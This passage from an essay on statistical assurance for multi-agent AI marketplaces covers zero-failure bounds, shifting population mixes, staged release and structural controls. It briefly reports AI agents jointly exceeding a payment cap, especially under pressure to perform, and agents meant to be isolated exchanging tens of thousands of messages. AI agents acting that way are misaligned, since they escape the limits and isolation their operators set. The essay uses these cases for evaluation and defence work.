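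To tell these apart, a researcher has to remove the interaction and see what changes. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose was evaluation and found that most don't do this. Of 21 that studied weaknesses a single agent could also have, only six ran a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but it might also have worked on one member alone. Of 36 works on failures with no meaningful single-agent version, 12 varied the relation between the agents, for example by removing a communication link.

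Only 18 of the 44 works gave the exact number of agents, which a reader would need to calculate coverage. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44, so the works provide almost no evidence about populations that agents join and leave.

The marketplace team can run the comparison on its own failures by taking a failing run, replacing one agent with a cautious one, and replaying the episode several times. If the failure persists, that agent wasn't necessary, and the team leaves the replacement in place before trying the next agent. If the team restored each agent before testing the next, and either of two lenders could start the chain alone, the tests would suggest that neither lender mattered. With 20 replays for each of 30 agents, this takes 600 runs and leaves a small group whose members all seem necessary. A team with no failing run can try the procedure on its longest chains, though starting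 a chain of six may take fewer agents than starting a chain of ten.

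## Why zero-failure bounds weaken in populations of agents

The number of runs needed to cover every combination of agents rises steeply with the size of the trigger set, but the zero-failure bound doesn't depend on how many combinations exist. A thousand independent runs from the deployment distribution with no failures give a bound of 0.3% whether there are two possible configurations or 4^300, because the formula uses only the confidence level and the number of runs.

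A thousand runs can bound the failure rate even though they try almost none of the 4^30 ways to assign types to the agents. Suppose all the assignments are equally likely and 1% of them, more than ten million billion, lead to failure. Each run then has a 1% chance of using one of those assignments, so 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce a failure.

The better objection to the bound is therefore that its premises may be false, not that the space is too large to test. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that the standard IEC 61508 attaches to the bound. There must be more than 100 tests, all independent of one another and following the same distribution as real use. None may fail, and some mechanism must detect any failure that occurs. These conditions are harder to meet in a marketplace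 that strangers can join with their own agents than in software that shuts down a reactor, which can come close to meeting them all.

### When the population mix changes

In testing, each agent had a one-in-four chance of being a lender. Suppose lending becomes popular after release and the share rises to one half. If a trigger set consists of k particular agents who must all be lenders, its probability goes from (1/4)^k to (1/2)^k, an increase by a factor of

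(1/2)^k / (1/4)^k = 2^k.

A trigger set of five becomes 32 times as likely, and a set of ten becomes 1,024 times as likely. Smaller changes in the mix matter too.

| Share of lenders after release | Two agents | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times as likely | 2.5 times | 6.2 times |
| 40% | 2.6 times | 10 times | 110 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |

The 0.3% bound allows three trigger sets of five agents, which would cause failures in about 0.29% of test runs but in about 9% of runs with half the agents lending. Larger sets can raise the failure rate by more. If 3,100 trigger sets of ten are scattered at random among the 30 agents, about 0.22% of test runs fail, and a batch of 1,000 has roughly one chance in nine of containing no failure. With half the agents lending, about 41% of runs fail. The rate rises by a factor of about 180, rather than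 the 1,024 for a single set of ten, because several trigger sets now often come up in the same run.

Some triggers become less likely. If the other three types each shrink to a sixth of the population, a set of five imitators comes up about eight times less often than before. But a team that has found no failures can't tell which sort of trigger its marketplace has.

The risk can rise even if the overall share of lenders stays at a quarter. Suppose half of all marketplaces have no lenders, and in the other half each agent is a lender with probability one half. Five particular agents are then all lenders in 1/2 × 1/32 of marketplaces, or one in 64, which is 16 times the rate in testing. For ten agents, it is 512 times the rate in testing. Lenders could easily cluster like this if users choose the same agent as their business partners do.

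### A bound for a different mix

Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound that allows for such differences. They divide situations into classes, such as the kinds of incident that a reactor's protection system must respond to. Class i has nᵢ clean tests, an unknown failure probability qᵢ, and a share pᵢ of the situations in real use. The chance of a clean record is at most e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …), so a record with at least an α chance of occurring requires

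n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α).

The failure probability in real use is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …. In the worst case, all the failures belong to the class with the largest ratio of use to tests, where each unit of the limited sum adds most to the total. The bound is therefore

ln(1/α) × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ.

If each class's share of the tests matches its share of real use, every ratio is 1/n and the formula becomes the rule of three. If one class becomes S times as common as it was in testing, and no other class grows by more, the bound is S times as high. The derivation assumes that the failure probability within each class stays the same.

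Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes.

| Class | Clean tests | Share in testing | Share in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% |

When each class has the same share of tests as of real use, the 95% bound is 0.1%. But six clean tests of class 3 show only that it fails less than 39% of the time. If class 3 makes up 10.2% of real use, the bound for the whole system is 0.102 × 0.39, or about 4%. The simpler, more conservative formula gives 5.1%.

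For the marketplace, the classes could be the possible numbers of lenders. About 0.08% of test runs have 16 or more lenders, so there is a 44% chance that the team's 1,000 runs include none. If half the agents become lenders, 43% of runs will have at least 16. If the team has never seen such a run, it can't rule out that every such run fails, so its bound for the new mix must be at least 43%.

### Thirty agents make one trial

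A chain of ten defaults is an outcome of a whole run, and the agents in a run trade with one another and face the same shocks. In terms of the design effect, they form one cluster and count as one trial. A thousand runs with 30 agents each therefore count as 1,000 trials, and the rule of three gives a bound of 0.3%. Using the 30,000 individual trading records instead would give 0.01%, thirty times lower than the valid bound.

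Copies of the same model raise a separate problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Australian government, warns that a single flaw can repeat identically across a population. Multiplying the agents' separate failure probabilities is therefore invalid, because the agents may fail together, as separately written versions of a program may. The bound for the marketplace isn't invalidated, because the 1,000 runs used the same copies with the same flaw.

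Using different models may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

### From a rate per run to failures per day

An operator with 900,000 marketplaces completes about 10,000 of the 90-day episodes every day. If the failure probability is 0.3%, about 30 of them fail each day. Every 2.4 hours, the operator completes as many episodes as the team's entire test of 1,000 runs.

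The team needs about 30,000 clean runs to show at 95% confidence that failures will average no more than one a day. Showing that they will average no more than one a year would take about 11 million clean runs, which would cost $22 million at $2 a run.

These averages are correct even if failures in different marketplaces coincide, but the consequences may be very different. If every marketplace runs on the same model and reacts the same way to one rare event, a failure probability of 0.3% could mean no failures on most days and 10,000 on about one day in 333. The team can't distinguish this from a steady 30 a day with its current runs, because each one simulates a single marketplace with its own shocks. To do so, it would have to simulate many marketplaces facing the same event.

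### Agents that change after release

A zero-failure bound also applies only to the system that produced the failure-free runs. Reid and colleagues point out that agents and the links between them may change during deployment, and that agents adapt to their environment and to one another's strategies. They conclude that what evaluators test before release differs widely from what happens afterwards.

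The marketplace could by itself raise the share of agents that lend from a quarter to a half. Imitators, who are a quarter of the population, copy the previous week's top earner, so a few profitable weeks for lenders could leave every imitator lending too. The simulator can reproduce this within a 90-day run. But if every run starts with fresh agents, it can't show the effects of imitators keeping their habits from one three-month period to the next.

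Agents can also react to one another, which a simulator with fixed customers would miss. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical market in which one seller lowers its price slightly and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The seller responds by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. A test of one shopping agent against fixed prices would show the agent finding a bargain but miss these price increases.

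An update to a shared model can change every copy at once, and the old version's failure-free runs may then provide little evidence about the new version, as with self-driving cars after an update.

Researchers have paid this premise little attention. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time. One person screened the papers, and the survey did not judge their quality, so the counts show where researchers have worked but don't measure how much they have solved.

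### When tests of the parts are enough

Testing 30 agents separately is easier than simulating them together, and for some systems it is enough. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a bound for a whole system from tests of its components that found no failures. They intended the bound for nuclear protection systems, where engineers may not have all the hardware available at once.

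The assessor first identifies each *minimal cutset*, a set of components whose combined failure would make the system fail, but which would be harmless if any one of them worked. The assessor adds up the clean tests of the components in each minimal cutset and takes the smallest total, N_min. The bound is then ln(1/α)/N_min, or about 3/N_min at 95% confidence.

Suppose three differently written programs vote on whether to shut down a reactor, and the system fails if any two are wrong. If each program passes 1,000 tests without a failure, any two have passed 2,000 between them, so the bound is 0.15%. The tests add up because the worst case is a fault that two programs share, which a test of either one could have exposed, so the method doesn't need to assume that the programs fail independently. If the engineers instead run 100 tests on each of two programs and 2,800 on the third, the two least-tested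 programs have only 200 tests between them, so N_min is 200 and the bound rises to 1.5%.

If all three programs are identical and receive the same inputs, they always fail together. All 3,000 tests then count towards the same failure, and the bound is 0.1% however the engineers divide the tests. Agents in a marketplace receive different inputs because they have different debts, notes and trading partners, so a team with 30 copies of one language model can't pool their results on this basis.

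The bigger obstacle is the method's assumption that the system can't fail unless a component does. Ten agents can default in a chain even though each followed its instructions and lent within its own limit. Let r be the probability that the marketplace fails while no agent fails by its own standard. If one faulty agent is enough to cause a failure and each agent has 1,000 clean tests, then

p ≤ 0.3% + r.

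The 30,000 tests of single agents contain no information about r.

Both 2026 reviews reach the same conclusion. Reid and colleagues write that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system, and they recommend testing the agents together in the configuration that will be used. Mirto and colleagues note that failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools, users and other agents work together, so tests have to follow whole episodes.

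Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured one such failure. They simulated a company in which five customer-service agents dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a finance agent reviewed larger requests. The company also capped the total paid to one customer. The agents could look up earlier payments, but the total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 episodes (78%). This happened with all ten language models, in at least two of the six episodes for each.

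If five agents may each pay $15 and their shared cap is $40, they can pay out $75 without any of them exceeding its own limit. All five would pass a test that checked each agent only against its own limit. Ma and colleagues designed the simulation to make this problem observable, so the 78% doesn't estimate how often it happens in real companies. When they put the agents under more pressure to perform, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often.

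Sometimes the tester doesn't know that the agents can interact. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. An analyst who counted them as 1,200 independent trials would have been wrong about both the number of trials and the system under test.

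### Testing several mixes

When the population mix is uncertain, the cheapest remedy is to test several mixes and report the worst result. The marketplace team could test equal shares, then four more mixes in which one type makes up half the population. At 1,000 runs per mix, this costs $10,000. If no run fails, the 0.3% bound holds for all five mixes at once with 95% confidence. The team doesn't need to correct for testing five mixes, because if any one of them failed more than 0.3% of the time, its 1,000 runs would all pass less than 5% of the time. The team must report every mix it tried, since leaving out one that failed would be another way of retrying until the system passes.

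Tests at both ends of a range also bound the failure probability in the middle. Suppose the team has 1,000 clean runs with 25% lenders and 1,000 with 50%. Together they bound the average failure probability of the two mixes at 0.15%. With 37.5% lenders, runs with exactly 11 lenders are 2.8 times as common as in the two sets combined, which is the highest ratio for any number of lenders. If the other three types always share the remainder equally, the failure probability at 37.5% is at most 2.8 × 0.15%, or 0.42%.

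A bound for every possible mix is much more expensive. Bishop and Povyakalo show how many tests each class needs when the assessor knows only an upper limit on its share of real use:

tests per class = (largest share / target bound) × ln(1/α).

The marketplace has 5,456 population mixes. If no mix will account for more than 1% of real episodes, a bound of 0.3% requires about 10 runs of each mix, or roughly 55,000 runs in total. If a single mix could account for all real episodes, the same bound requires about 1,000 runs of each, or 5.4 million in total. Both figures assume that agents still take their positions at random and that customers behave as they did in testing.

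### Declaring the conditions and checking them

A team can avoid much of this weakening by stating the conditions under which its bound holds, such as a limit on the share of lenders, independent assignment of types, and named model versions. It still has to allow for variation within the limit. If lenders may rise from 25% to 30% of agents, the failure probability could in principle grow by a factor of 1.2^30, or about 237, which would raise a bound of 0.3% to 71%. If the team can justify assuming that no trigger set contains more than five agents, the factor is at most 2.5 and the bound is about 0.75%. That assumption is hard to justify when the absence of a cautious agent can be part of the trigger, because the trigger set then includes every agent.

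The operator has to check after release that the conditions still hold. A random sample of 1,000 agents is enough to detect a rise in the overall share of lenders from 25% to 30%, which is more than three times the standard error. Detecting clusters requires a count for each marketplace, because the overall share can stay constant while lenders gather in half the marketplaces. The operator also has to classify agents by their current behavior, since an update may make an agent classified as cautious lend freely.

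Monitoring detects a change only after it has begun, so the operator needs a way to act quickly. Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which automatically slow or pause activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, and mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. The operator needs to test these safeguards as part of the marketplace, because a payment freeze can itself cause defaults.

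### Releasing in stages

Staged release replaces simulated runs with real ones, so the team no longer has to assume that the simulator matches the world. After n independent clean episodes, the 95% bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. If the next stage has g times as many episodes as all the earlier ones together, the expected number of failures in it is at most

g × n × 3/n = 3g.

A stage as large as everything before it could therefore produce up to three failures on average, and one ten times as large could produce up to 30, regardless of n. The operator can choose g based on how many failures it could tolerate.

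This only works if later users resemble earlier ones. Early adopters may use more cautious agents, and a failure that requires many connected marketplaces can't occur while there are only a few. Each stage of the marketplace's release also takes at least 90 days, and the underlying model may change in that time. Failures in a staged release also cost real people money, unlike failures in simulation. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed test environment with few agents and a small set of permitted actions, then adding complexity as confidence in the safeguards grows.

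### Limiting how agents affect one another

Limiting how agents interact makes the premises easier to satisfy. Suppose every agent must keep enough spare cash to cover everything that other agents owe it. One agent's default then can't cause another's unless the second agent has broken the rule, and a chain of ten defaults requires at least nine agents to break it. This restores the condition that the system can't fail unless components do. If each of 30 differently built agents passes 1,000 realistic tests of whether it keeps the rule, the agents in every minimal cutset have passed at least 9,000 tests in total, and Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is about 0.03%. The tests must still put each agent under the pressures it would face from the other agents, which is difficult without simulating those agents.

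The marketplace could instead enforce the rule itself by refusing any sale on credit that the seller can't cover. Chains of ten would then depend mainly on one piece of ordinary software, whatever the population mix. Engineers can test that software and also examine its structure, as Dijkstra recommended. This would reduce credit and probably trade, and Reid and colleagues warn more generally that tight restrictions on agents narrow what they are useful for.

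Ma and colleagues tested repairs of this general kind, changing the controls in a workflow but not the models. After the repair to the compensation workflow, the total stayed within the cap in all 20 new episodes, which used a single language model. Twenty independent episodes without a breach still allow a breach probability of up to 14%. An AI auditor reported other problems in nine of the 20 episodes: five related interaction risks, three operational failures and one unconfirmed lead.
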